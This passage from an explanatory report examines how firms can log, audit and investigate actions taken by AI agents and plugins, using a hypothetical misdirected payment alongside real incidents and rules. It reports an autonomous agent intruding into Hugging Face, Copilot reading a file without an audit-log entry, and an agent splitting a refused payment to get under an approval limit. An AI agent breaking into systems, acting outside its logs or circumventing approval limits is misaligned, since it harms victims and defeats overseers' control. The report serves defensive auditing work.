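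The banks knew roughly how much money they held, but needed Synapse's ledger to work out whose it was. A payment service would have the same problem with a plugin that pays 300 firms' invoices from one account. If the plugin's owner went bankrupt, Ana's firm might have to use its own harness log to prove its claim. In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, proposed that banks have direct and continuous access to ledgers like Synapse's and reconcile them daily.

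### What Drift's customers could see

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025 an intruder stole the tokens from Salesloft, Drift's owner, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) places the Salesforce thefts between 8 and 18 August.

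One victim, Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August with Drift's credential and spent several days studying its contents. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare rebuilt these events from the logs that remained.

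| Question | What Cloudflare could find in its own logs | What only Salesloft's side could show |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential did the intruder use? | Drift's | How the intruder obtained the token |
| When did the attack start? | 12 August, with a related attempt on 9 August | March, in Salesloft's own systems |
| What did the intruder do? | Ran queries, exported support cases, deleted the job | Copied code, added a guest user, took customers' tokens |
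| Which other companies did it affect? | Nothing | The customers whose tokens Drift held |

Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't learn that it was affected until 23 August. Until then, an investigator who checked only the credential would have attributed the export to a trusted chat agent. The internet addresses and program names in the log were better clues, since they didn't match Drift's normal activity.

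A vendor may hold part of a customer's "own" log. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to check their Salesforce monitoring logs and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the intruder had run. Cloudflare notes that traffic between two outside companies is difficult to log.

Only Salesloft could see the start of the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruder entered the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Salesloft says that the intrusion began on 22 March and that on 26 August, 157 days later, it hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. By then, a vendor that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none from before 28 May.

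### Copilot's log and the Hugging Face intrusion

A log can also be missing a field without the customer knowing. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it. Copilot produced the summary, but the audit log didn't show that it had opened the document. Microsoft fixed the fault in August and told Korman it didn't plan to notify customers. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had described a similar gap a year earlier.

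A company that searched its log for everyone who had read a confidential file could have missed people who read it through Copilot, and the log would have shown no sign that entries were missing. Korman found the gap by performing an action and then checking the log. Ana's firm could test a plugin the same way, by using it to send a small payment to one of the firm's own accounts.

The autonomous agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also left investigators with an incomplete record. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, quotes Brian Kuan, a software developer, who says that the agent took about 17,600 actions over five days and that Hugging Face admits in its own account that investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Kuan plans to sell a service for checking agents' logs, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty, but a person reading one action a minute without a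 break would need about twelve days to read all 17,600.

### What auditors ask of outside record-keepers

Companies have long paid others to run their payrolls and process their payments, so auditors have a routine for checking records that a supplier keeps. The supplier can hire an independent auditor to write a SOC 1 report, which covers the controls that matter for its customers' financial statements. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

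If the plugin's owner has a clean Type 2 report, that is useful evidence that the owner generally checks supplier details before paying. But the report won't contain the log entry for invoice 7731, which the auditor may never have examined. The report's conclusions may also depend on customers having controls of their own, such as reviewing a daily list of payments. If Ana's firm doesn't review the list, it can't rely fully on the report. And the owner may leave its subcontractors out of the report. If the wrong account number came from an outside supplier directory that was left out, Ana's firm can't use the report to judge whether the directory's data was reliable.

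For listed American companies, the PCAOB's standard AS 2601 covers how auditors deal with such suppliers. If the supplier's work affects the accounts, the auditor has to understand the relevant controls, and can use the supplier's report, ask for more information through the customer, or visit the supplier. An auditor who still can't get enough evidence should qualify the audit opinion or decline to give one. This puts pressure on the customer, but AS 2601 doesn't require the supplier to keep or release anything.

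Under the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), an outside company that prepares or maintains a broker's required records must file a signed undertaking with the SEC. The company promises to let officials examine the records and to promptly supply true, complete and current copies.

Cloud companies objected that they only provided storage and couldn't make that promise, so the SEC added an alternative. A provider can instead acknowledge that the records belong to the broker and promise not to obstruct the SEC's access. But the broker must be able to access the records independently, without first asking the provider to send copies or decrypt them.

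Independent access is a good test for plugins too. If Ana's firm has to email the plugin's owner for a log, it lacks independent access, just as the Post Office lacked independent access to Fujitsu's audit store. The rule covers only the records that brokers must keep, which may not include a plugin's supplier lookups. The outside company also makes its promise to the SEC, so a broker's customer can't use that promise to demand a log.

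Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required certain terms in contracts between technology suppliers and most financial firms, including banks, insurers and payment companies. Every contract must let the firm recover its data if the supplier becomes insolvent, and must require the supplier to help when an incident occurs. If the supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm and its regulator the right to inspect and audit the supplier and copy relevant documents.

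DORA's audit rights also have gaps. They let a customer inspect a supplier's records, but they don't require the supplier to log every tool call. The supplier can propose other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect its other customers' rights. The full audit rights apply only when a plugin supports an important function, and a plugin that pays a few invoices may not qualify.

| Measure | Who has the duty | Could it bind a small plugin vendor? |
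|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 report | Nobody, unless a contract requires one | Only by contract, and the cost may be too high |
| AS 2601 | Auditors of listed American companies | No |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers and those who keep their required records | Yes, if it keeps such records for a broker |
| DORA | EU financial firms, which must include the terms in contracts | Yes, through a contract with such a firm |
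| Ordinary contract | Whoever signs it | Yes, if the customer can persuade it to sign |

Ana's firm isn't a bank or a broker, so it depends on an ordinary contract. It may have little bargaining power with a large vendor, and a small vendor may have no lawyer to negotiate with. The firm could ask whether the vendor already has financial customers, because a vendor that has accepted DORA's terms for a bank can offer the same terms to others at little extra cost.

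### Signed receipts for each call

A signed receipt would give Ana's firm evidence at the time of the payment, before any dispute. The plugin would return it with the word "executed", signed with its owner's key. For invoice 7731, it could contain:

- a hash of the call as the plugin received it
- the sum, the destination account and the source of the account number
- the payment service's reference
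- the time, and a number in a sequence that the plugin keeps for this customer.

The firm would store the receipt itself, so the owner couldn't delete it, let it expire or change the account number later. The sequence number helps reveal missing receipts. If the firm has receipts 211 and 213, it knows to ask for 212. The owner could still sign a false statement, but it would have to do so before it knew what the firm would find.

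The plugin can also withhold the receipt. Suppose it mistakenly pays the account ending in 3306, and its owner's software detects the mistake and drops the connection without replying. The firm can prove that it sent a call, but not that the plugin received it. A network failure could also leave the firm without a receipt, so a missing receipt doesn't prove that the plugin's owner is hiding something. Later receipts may not reveal the gap either, because the plugin can give the withheld receipt's number to the next payment.

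Requiring the plugin to sign a receipt before it sees the call doesn't help, because the firm could collect the receipt and never send the call. The firm would then have a signed acknowledgement of a request that the plugin had never read.

### Why a fair exchange needs a third party

Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem, in which either both sides should get what they want or neither should. Here the firm wants a receipt and the company running the plugin wants the call. In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner showed that no procedure can guarantee a fair exchange between two parties who may cheat unless they have a trusted third party. In 1980 Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi had proved a similar result for signing contracts.

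In a simple version of the argument, the two sides exchange messages one at a time. Neither side has what it wants at the start, and both do at the end. Each message goes to only one side, so one of them must get what it wants first, and it can then stop and leave the other with nothing. Adding more messages only changes when someone can cheat. If the two sides release their secrets a few bits at a time, each gains less by stopping early, but one of them will always be slightly ahead.

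The third party doesn't have to handle every call. In 2003 the cryptographer Silvio Micali published a method that uses one only when something goes wrong. With Ana's firm and the plugin, it would work like this:

1. The harness encrypts the call so that only the plugin can read it. It then adds a second layer of encryption that only the third party can remove, and sends the package to the plugin.
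2. The plugin can't read the call yet. It signs a receipt for the package and returns it.
3. The harness sends the call in a form the plugin can read.
4. If the harness fails to do so, the plugin sends the package and its receipt to the third party. The third party removes the outer layer, sends the call to the plugin and sends the receipt to the firm.

The plugin can read the call only if the firm gets a receipt. The firm can't cheat by taking the receipt and withholding the call, because the plugin can always recover the call. The third party never learns what the call says, because the inner layer of encryption stays in place.

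This establishes whether the plugin received the request, but not what it did next, because the third party has no control over the payment. The payment service does, so it would be the natural third party to collect a receipt for the result. It could refuse to send money until the plugin had submitted a signed receipt stating the account number and where that number came from, and then forward the receipt to the firm. The payment service would have to agree to this, and a single small customer is unlikely to persuade it.

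Without such an arrangement, the firm can still ask the payment service where the money went. If a plugin withholds a receipt, the main thing it can hide is why it chose that account.

### Halo-record and the need for a witness

Vendors can also keep a log that their customers can check. Kuan's halo-record is a small, free program that a vendor builds into its agent. As Zorz describes it, the program writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval as one line in a hash chain. Anyone with the file can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission.

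Like any hash chain, this one needs an outside copy of its latest hash. Otherwise, the vendor could delete a day it wanted to hide and recompute the rest. A witness outside the vendor's control therefore has to store that hash and the line count regularly. If the witness records 412 lines at noon and the vendor later produces a log with only 411 lines up to noon, anyone comparing the counts can see that the log was changed.

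Kuan hopes to fund his work by running a witness service. For its own purposes, Ana's firm could fetch the two numbers itself each evening at almost no cost. An outside witness would be better if the firm expected to show the log to a court or a supplier, since either might suspect the firm of changing its copy.

A witness can't detect an action that the vendor never recorded. Like Sharif's format, halo-record replaces the raw arguments with a hash, though it adds a redacted summary. The firm might therefore need the vendor to have kept the original arguments and be willing to produce them in order to see the account number.

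Kuan told Zorz that vendors adopt such logs to help close sales, though he also said most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying them out. Sales may motivate small vendors more than regulation does, because few of the financial rules apply to them.

### Who is responsible for the joined trail

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give responsibility for joining the trails across organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the agents and passes results between them. Their report on managing the risks of agents is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

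This is a sensible choice, because the operator of that layer decides which outside services to connect and can refuse those with poor records. But the guidance doesn't give the operator any right to another company's log. It also fits less well when the orchestration is split between companies. If Ana's firm runs the purchasing agent and the plugin secretly uses its own agent, neither company can see the whole path.

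Bengio and colleagues also say that regulators and standards bodies are converging on a baseline of automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive trails. That seems optimistic about the law, since their most explicit example, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, doesn't require protection against tampering. They advise developers to let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf, which is more useful to someone in Ana's position because she could then see a payment record before a dispute began.

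### What to obtain before connecting a plugin

The firm has the most bargaining power before it connects the plugin, so it should ask for the following then, and test what it can instead of accepting a written assurance.

| What to obtain | How to test or specify it | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A log entry for every call, including lookups and failed attempts | Make a small payment and a deliberately invalid request, then ask for both entries | No log |
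| A written retention period | Match it to the time limit for disputes, and include backups | Expired log |
| Direct access, or a copy sent daily | Download an entry without the vendor's help | Log the firm can't obtain |
| The firm's trace identifier, the account number and its source, and the payment reference | Check that the test entry contains all of them | Missing fields |
| A record of every change that vendor staff make to customer data | Ask for a sample showing who made a change and what it was | Missing fields and an interested writer |
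| Signed receipts, or a chained log with an outside witness | Verify one receipt or fetch the witness's numbers | An interested writer |
| The payment service's own record, obtained directly | Compare it with the plugin's entry for the test payment | An interested writer |
| The names of subcontractors, with the same logging terms for each | Ask which of them the test payment passed through | Any of the five, one company further away |
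| A deadline for reporting breaches | Set it in days, with a named contact at both companies | Logs that expire before anyone asks |

For payments in the EU, 13 months is a reasonable minimum retention period, because payers generally have that long to report an unauthorised or wrongly executed payment. Businesses can agree on a shorter reporting period with their payment provider. A firm that might sue or face a claim should keep its own copies for longer.

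The contract can also specify who bears a loss when the record is missing. The Post Office made sub-postmasters pay for shortfalls they had no means of investigating. A fairer clause would make the plugin's owner liable for any disputed payment for which it can't produce a complete log entry. This would give the owner a reason to keep good logs, although a very small company might not have the money to pay.

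Some useful plugins will fail most of these tests. That hardly matters for low-stakes work, such as looking up an exchange rate. But a firm should not let such a plugin take high-stakes actions that the firm can't undo, such as paying a new account, deleting the only copy of a file or sending confidential data to an outsider. A plugin that saves two euros of staff time per invoice would have to process 2,400 invoices to make up for one lost payment of 4,800 euros.

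Refusing also has a drawback, because strict terms favour large vendors that can afford lawyers and auditors, and a large vendor's records aren't necessarily better, as Horizon showed. The firm can often avoid the choice by having the plugin read the invoice and prepare the payment, while its own software checks the account number against the supplier list and sends the money from the firm's bank account. The firm then holds the records of the decision and the payment, and needs the plugin's log only to find out why a draft payment was wrong.

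## Investigating an incident and judging what the records prove

Ana's firm now has its harness and gateway logs, the payment service's answer about reference P-5518 and, if the plugin's owner cooperates, an extract from the plugin's log. Computer crime investigators have an established procedure for turning records like these into evidence. NIST's guide *SP 800-86* (2006) covers the process from collecting data to reporting on it. The international standard *ISO/IEC 27037* (2012) deals mainly with finding, collecting and preserving digital evidence.

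### From preservation to a timeline

For invoice 7731, an investigator would take six steps in this order.

1. Preserve the records. The firm pauses the agent, switches off automatic deletion, and asks the plugin's owner, the model vendor and the payment service in writing to keep what they have. NIST advises ranking sources by their likely value, how soon they could disappear and how much effort they take to collect.
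2. Copy and hash. The investigator copies each log, checks that the copy and the original have the same hash, and works only on the copy.
3. Log every transfer. A custody record lists everyone who holds each file, with times and reasons.
4. Establish how far the companies' clocks differ.
5. Build a timeline. It keeps each log's original time beside the corrected one, and marks any gaps.
6. Test rival explanations. The investigator works out what records each explanation would have left, and looks for records that contradict it.

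The custody record could begin like this, again with shortened hashes:

| Time | Event | Person responsible | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Exported the harness log | Firm's investigator | a41c |
| 09:25 | Exported the gateway log | Gateway operator, with the investigator watching | 7be0 |
| 11:40 | Downloaded the payment service's statement | Firm's investigator | 19d3 |
| 14:05 | Gave copies of all three to an outside examiner | Firm's investigator | a41c, 7be0, 19d3 |

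The matching hashes show that the examiner received the files the investigator collected, but not whether anyone edited the harness log before 09:10. Nian and colleagues similarly point out that signing a log after an incident protects it only from then on. For the earlier hours, the firm has to rely on its hash chain and the gateway's separate record.

When a cloud company holds a log, the investigator usually gets an export rather than a disk to copy. The export's contents depend on the search that produced it, so the custody record should include the exact search, the account that ran it and the time zone.

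The logs can help an investigator estimate the difference between the clocks. If the plugin's reply is genuine, the payment happened between the harness's call at 10:02:11 and the reply at 10:02:15, by the harness's clock. If the payment service had recorded the payment at 10:02:19, the service's clock would be 4 to 8 seconds ahead of the harness's, and the investigator could subtract 6 seconds from the service's other entries, give or take 2. Further pairs of calls and replies would narrow the range.

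### What else to keep when an agent acted

A forensic copy of a payroll computer contains the payroll program, but a copy of Ana's harness doesn't contain the language model, the plugin or the web pages the agent read. Any of these may change within days, so the investigator should collect the following as well as the logs.

| Item | What to keep | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and the vendor's request numbers | The vendor may change a model without renaming it |
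| Instructions | Full text of the standing prompt and rule files | A small change in wording can change the agent's choice |
| Model input | Everything sent to the model at each call, including summaries | The conversation on Ana's screen may differ from what the model received |
| Retrieved text | Documents, web pages and stored memories as the model read them | The originals may change or disappear |
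| Tools | Descriptions, plugin version and full replies | The plugin's owner can change them after approval |
| Approvals | Who approved what, and when | Many logs omit them |

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness write a record whenever information moves between the model's input, the conversation history, stored memory and the outside world. One reason is that harnesses summarise long conversations. In one set of tests they cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. If Ana had written "only pay accounts on our supplier list" early in a long conversation, that sentence might have been missing from the model's input when it made the call. An investigator needs both the conversation and the summary to find this out.

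The input text may not fully explain a decision either. Model servers store intermediate results in a cache to avoid processing the same text twice. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents that abandoned a line of work and started again. In 25 of 63 cases, data left in the cache changed a protected decision, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. They expect the problem mainly where a server keeps its state after the agent abandons the work, and recommend logging the cache's identifier where the server exposes it.

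### Running the agent again

*ISO/IEC 27037* calls for work that other examiners can repeat with the same results. They can repeat an investigator's hashes, searches and timelines, but they often can't reproduce the agent's output, because a language model may give a different answer to the same input.

Reruns are still the best way to test what influenced an agent. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. It proposes restoring the agent to a saved state and continuing the run with one thing in its history changed.

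To test whether the outsider's line in the altered invoice affects the payment, an investigator can restore the agent to the moment before it read the invoice, connect it to a dummy payment service, and run it 20 times with the line and 20 times without. If the agent pays the new account 13 times with the line and never without it, the line very probably affects which account the agent pays.

Even if none of 20 reruns repeats a mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a firm whose agent pays hundreds of invoices a week would see such a mistake often.

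*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, applies the method more widely. Where feasible, it varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately, and it labels the cause "unknown" when it can't isolate it. Investigators should do the same, because people under pressure to close a case tend to pick the most likely cause.

Reruns would add little for invoice 7731 because the agent sent no account number and the firm can't restore the plugin to its earlier state. The firm could replay the plugin's recorded reply, but the money had already gone before that reply arrived.

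### Searching for other suspect payments

After one bad payment, the firm will want to know whether there were others. Auditors run a similar search on journal entries, the individual postings in a company's ledger. Managers can falsify accounts by posting entries that bypass the usual controls, so the PCAOB's standard AS 2401 requires auditors to select entries and examine the evidence behind them. It lists typical features of fraudulent entries, such as seldom-used accounts, people who don't normally make entries, round numbers, and postings at the end of a period with little explanation. Auditors often add tests for odd hours and for amounts just below an approval limit.

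| Ledger test | Counterpart for tool calls | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| People who rarely make entries | First call by an employee, agent or plugin version | Well |
| Seldom-used accounts | First payment to a bank account | Well, if the log contains the account number |
| Amounts just under a limit | Payments of 950 to 999 euros where 1,000 needs a second signature | Well |
| Little or no explanation | A call with no request or earlier step behind it | Well, if the log links calls to requests |
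| Unusual hours | Calls at night or after the session ended | Poorly for scheduled agents, better for human approvals |
| Round numbers | A payment of exactly 5,000 euros | Poorly, since many genuine invoices are round |

Investigators should interpret the limit test differently for agents. A clerk who splits a 1,900-euro bill into two payments of 950 is probably avoiding a signature requirement. An agent could do the same just to finish the job after the harness refused the full amount. Investigators should look for a refusal followed by smaller payments to the same supplier, and shouldn't assume that anyone intended to evade the rule.

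These tests work only on entries in the log, so the firm should first reconcile the harness log with the records of the gateway and the payment service. Only the test for new accounts would have flagged invoice 7731, and the firm would have needed the payment service's data to run that test. The other tests would have missed the invoice because a regular user made an ordinary request on a working morning, and the amount was nowhere near the limit.

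### The five parts of a defensible verdict

Nian and colleagues define a five-part verdict that an auditor must be able to give at the end of an investigation. The firm can complete most of it from its own logs and the payment service's answer.

| Part | Invoice 7731 |
|---|---|
| The action | 4,800 euros sent to an account ending in 3306 |
| Its context | One request, one approval check, one call, no retries |
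| Whether it kept the rules | No, because nobody gave the second signature |
| Who was responsible | Ana, the purchasing agent and the plugin, with the source of the account number missing |
| How far to trust the record | The harness and gateway logs agree |

The third part has three possible answers: the agent kept the rule, the agent broke it, or the record lacks a field needed to tell. Suppose the firm also has a rule that the agent may pay only accounts on its supplier list. A payment to a listed account and a payment to an unlisted one would leave identical entries in the harness log, which has no field for the account number. The payment service's response includes that number, which shows that the payment broke the rule.

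Nian and colleagues argue that most agents fall short of this standard. They ran an automated security scan on the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner reported 617 findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

This is rather weak evidence about audit trails, because a tool can accept dangerous input and still log it perfectly. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence class. The scanner also raises many false alarms, at least on some software. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an AI assistant, an automatic filter dismissed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

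Their evidence that keeping good records adds little delay is stronger. Aegis, their recorder for tool calls, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call in a test of 1,000 calls, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply, so nobody would notice the extra delay. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a firm making 10,000 calls a day would get about 120 false alarms.

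### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Nian and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could work out which agent wrote what after the logs had disappeared. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes their method in full. Each agent gets a secret key, which slightly shifts the model's choice of words and leaves a statistical pattern in the text. The auditor later moves a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for places where the best match changes.

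They tested this on teams of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent, and the stretches of text it recovered overlapped the true ones by 81% to 84%. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, the method scored 21.5% to 24.5% on naming agents, against 0% to 4.2% for other methods. If that score is a simple share of correct answers, it is no better than guessing among four to six agents, but the measure may be stricter, since the other methods scored so low.

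The method requires keys to be set up before the text is written, and the auditor can't use it to check a rule or repair an altered record. It also wouldn't help Ana's firm much, because the single word "executed" is too short to carry a pattern.

All three studies tested tools from the researchers' own group, and none carried an audit of one system through from start to finish.

### How often software finds the failing step

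An agent's run can contain hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the one that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the main benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, people marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The first three methods gave a language model the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in successive halves. The best method for finding the step was right in 14.2% of cases, according to Shah and Kathrotia, and the best for naming the agent was right in 53.5%, according to Du and Chen's *Audita* (2026).

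Newer methods do much better, mostly by tracing how information passed from step to step. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first works out how the task should have gone, then separates the steps that introduced an error from those that passed it on. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the complaint and works backwards. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) follows handovers between agents and repeated numbers or phrases to choose which steps the model reads. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on a language model's internal activity while the model reads the log.

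| Method | Short runs, about 9 steps | Longer runs, about 52 steps | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% | Measured by Jin and colleagues |
| Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.1% | Best model for each set |
| Jiang and colleagues | 39.7% to 51.6% | 22.4% to 31.0% | Range over five recent models |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | Trained on other agents' runs |
| Luo and colleagues | 54.8% | 29.3% | Given the task's correct answer |

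Across both sets, Luo and colleagues found the right step in 46.7% of runs and the right agent in 66.3%. The highest score on the longer runs was 36.2%, from a rival method they reran with Claude Sonnet 5.5. So the best software still gets the step wrong more often than right. Someone investigating a real incident also usually doesn't have the correct answer to give the software.

Accuracy falls as runs get longer. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step that caused the failure in at most 23.6% of runs and came within five steps in 36.2%. Stronger models may not solve this by themselves, since Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at finding causes.

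Jin and colleagues reached a far higher score, 91.4%, on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. But they trained their program on runs from the same benchmark, whose makers produced each failure by inserting one error into a replayed run, so the program may have learned to recognise inserted errors. The same method scored only 33% to 45% on Who&When's own runs, which probably resemble a real incident more closely.

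More complete logs don't make the task easy either. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides 220 failed runs with fully observable traces, and Jin and colleagues' tool scored 35.7% and 27.0% for its first choice on the two parts they used. On the first part, its top five choices included the true step in 78% of runs, so a firm could reasonably use such a tool to decide which entries a person should read first.

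These methods also assume that the log is true, and the readers in *Hearsay* were poor at spotting false logs. None of the methods can identify a step in a log the firm doesn't have.

### AUDITA's graded responsibility

These tools rely on the log being accurate and identify only one culprit. Du and Chen's system, AUDITA, addresses both weaknesses. In it, each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect it intends.

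1. It sets aside any message that fails the signature and completeness checks.
2. It drops commands whose effects never reached the outcome.
3. It changes the remaining messages, reruns the events and sees whether the harm still happens.
4. It gives each party a degree of responsibility, and reports separately whether that party broke a duty.

The degree of responsibility is 1 / (|X| + |W|). X is a minimal set of messages whose change would have prevented the harm, and W is the set of other messages that the test has to hold fixed. If correcting one message alone would have prevented the harm, X contains one message, W is empty and the degree is 1.

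Suppose the plugin consults two supplier lists and pays the account ending in 3306 if either list contains that number. Both lists contain it. Correcting only one list doesn't stop the payment, so testing one correction at a time identifies no cause. Correcting both prevents the loss, so X has two members and each list has a degree of 1/2. These degrees aren't shares of the loss, and they needn't add up to 1.

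Separating duty from cause is useful for Ana's firm, which broke its own rule by paying without a second signature. A second person would have seen only the invoice number and the amount, and would probably have signed. AUDITA's verdict can express both that the firm breached a duty and that the breach made no difference.

Du and Chen tested AUDITA on teams of agents that solved school mathematics problems. They measured error as the total gap between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. The error was 0.589 for a language model reading the log and 0.159 for AUDITA. Two agents shared responsibility in 138 of the 145 harmful incidents, so a judge that had to name one culprit was bound to do badly. The comparison favours AUDITA somewhat, because the true answers use the same definition of responsibility as AUDITA does.

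In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, AUDITA blamed no one, while language models blamed somebody every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

The system needs to rerun events. If the models run on fixed software, one request at a time, the rerun can be exact. With a rented model, Du and Chen repeat the run and report a confidence interval. On Who&When's logs, which nobody can rerun, a simplified version of the system lost its advantage. It found 32.1% of the steps, while ordinary judging with the same model found between 25.5% and 33.7%.

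AUDITA also misses whatever happens outside the signed record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside it, 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible to the system, though it still blamed nobody wrongly. AUDITA would also miss the plugin's supplier lookup unless the plugin's owner adopted it too.

The verdict depends heavily on which duties the firm has written down. Changing the standard of conduct while keeping the facts the same changed the finding on who was culpable in 69.8% of cases. A firm should therefore set its rules for agents before an accident, when nobody knows whom they will benefit.

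### Getting a log admitted in court

Suppose the supplier sues in a US federal court and the firm wants to use its logs as evidence. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. The record must date from around the time of the event and come from someone with knowledge, and the business must have kept it as a regular practice. The other side can have the record excluded by showing that its source or the method used to make it was untrustworthy. The sub-postmasters could hardly make that argument without Horizon's data.

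A harness log contains several kinds of material. If Ana typed "the supplier has confirmed its new bank details", that is a person's statement, and the firm would need an exception to the hearsay rule to use it as proof of the confirmation. Her request to pay the invoice is an instruction and asserts nothing. A time stamp or a record of a tool call comes from a machine, and many US courts hold that purely automatic output isn't hearsay, because the rule covers only statements by people. The same reasoning may apply to a model's sentence such as "supplier's bank details verified", but that wouldn't make the sentence any more likely to be true.

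The firm must also show that the log is what the firm says it is. Under two rules in force since December 2017, the firm can do this with a written certificate instead of having an engineer testify just to introduce the file.

| Rule | What a qualified person certifies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 902(13) | The system that generated the record produces an accurate result | Whether the record is hearsay, and what it proves |
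| 902(14) | The copy is the same as the original, usually because their hashes match | Whether the original was true |

A certificate under Rule 902(14) suits the custody record above well. A Rule 902(13) certificate is harder to give for some harnesses. An engineer who knows that a harness silently drops rejected calls, as SWE-agent did, should hesitate to certify its log as complete.

The federal judiciary's rule-makers have also proposed a Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. It would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert who would normally be needed. The court would then have to apply its tests for expert witnesses, including sufficient data and a reliable method. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and on the usual timetable the rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

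Such a rule would clearly cover a program's opinion that "step 14 caused the loss," but probably not a plain list of tool calls. Courts that assess experts often ask for a method's error rate, and a tool that picks the wrong step more than half the time would be hard to defend.

### Bound by an act nobody can explain

An agent's reason for acting may not matter under contract law. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 500 boxes of paper when Ana wanted 50, and no one can find out why. The seller only wants to know whether the firm placed the order.

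Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and allows this to be proved in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The official comments treat a program as a tool of the person who uses it. Section 14 allows programs to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. A valid token and a signed order would therefore be strong evidence that the order binds the firm, though they would not show what caused it.

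UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The model law has legal force only where a country enacts it. Between the parties to a contract, an automated system's action is attributed to whichever party their agreed procedure identifies or, if they have no such procedure, to the person who used the system for that purpose. The other party can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user couldn't have expected it. For example, a seller who received an order for 500 boxes from a customer that always buys 50 might not be able to rely on it, but could probably rely on an order for 60.

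Payments have their own rules. The American act leaves out most transfers between banks. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a provider that sends money to the account number it received has carried out the order correctly, even if the account belongs to the wrong person. Since October 2025, providers in the euro area have also had to offer to check the payee's name against the account number before a credit transfer. Ana's firm can ask for the result of that check too.

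The firm probably still owes its supplier 4,800 euros, even if it doesn't know what caused the error, because paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt. To get the money back from somebody else, the firm needs to know the cause or have a contract that makes up for not knowing.

### Invoice 7731 without the plugin's log

In this verdict, a finding is "established" if separately written records agree and no other explanation fits them. It is "probable" if it fits best but depends partly on one company's uncorroborated account, and "undetermined" if at least two explanations fit equally well.

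The harness used delegated token 88213 to call the plugin, and the plugin paid from its owner's shared account. The firm's network blocked any route around the gateway. The investigator starts with the competing explanations.

| Explanation | Record it would have left | What the firm found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana picked the wrong invoice | A request for an invoice that wasn't due | Invoice 7731 was genuine and due | Rejected |
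| The agent used an outdated supplier list | An old account number in the call | The call contained no account number | Rejected |
| An outsider altered the invoice Ana received | 3306 on the firm's copy | The supplier's real account, ending in 8820 | Rejected, unless the plugin had a different copy |
| The payment service misdirected the money | A request for some other account | Its record shows a request for 3306 | Unlikely |
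| The plugin matched the wrong supplier | A faulty match in the plugin's log | No access | Open |
| Someone changed the details the plugin used | A change in the plugin's or a directory's records | No access | Open |

Two explanations remain, a software fault and theft. Both place the error on the plugin's side of the call, which is useful to know, but nothing the firm holds favours one over the other.

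### The same invoice with the plugin's log

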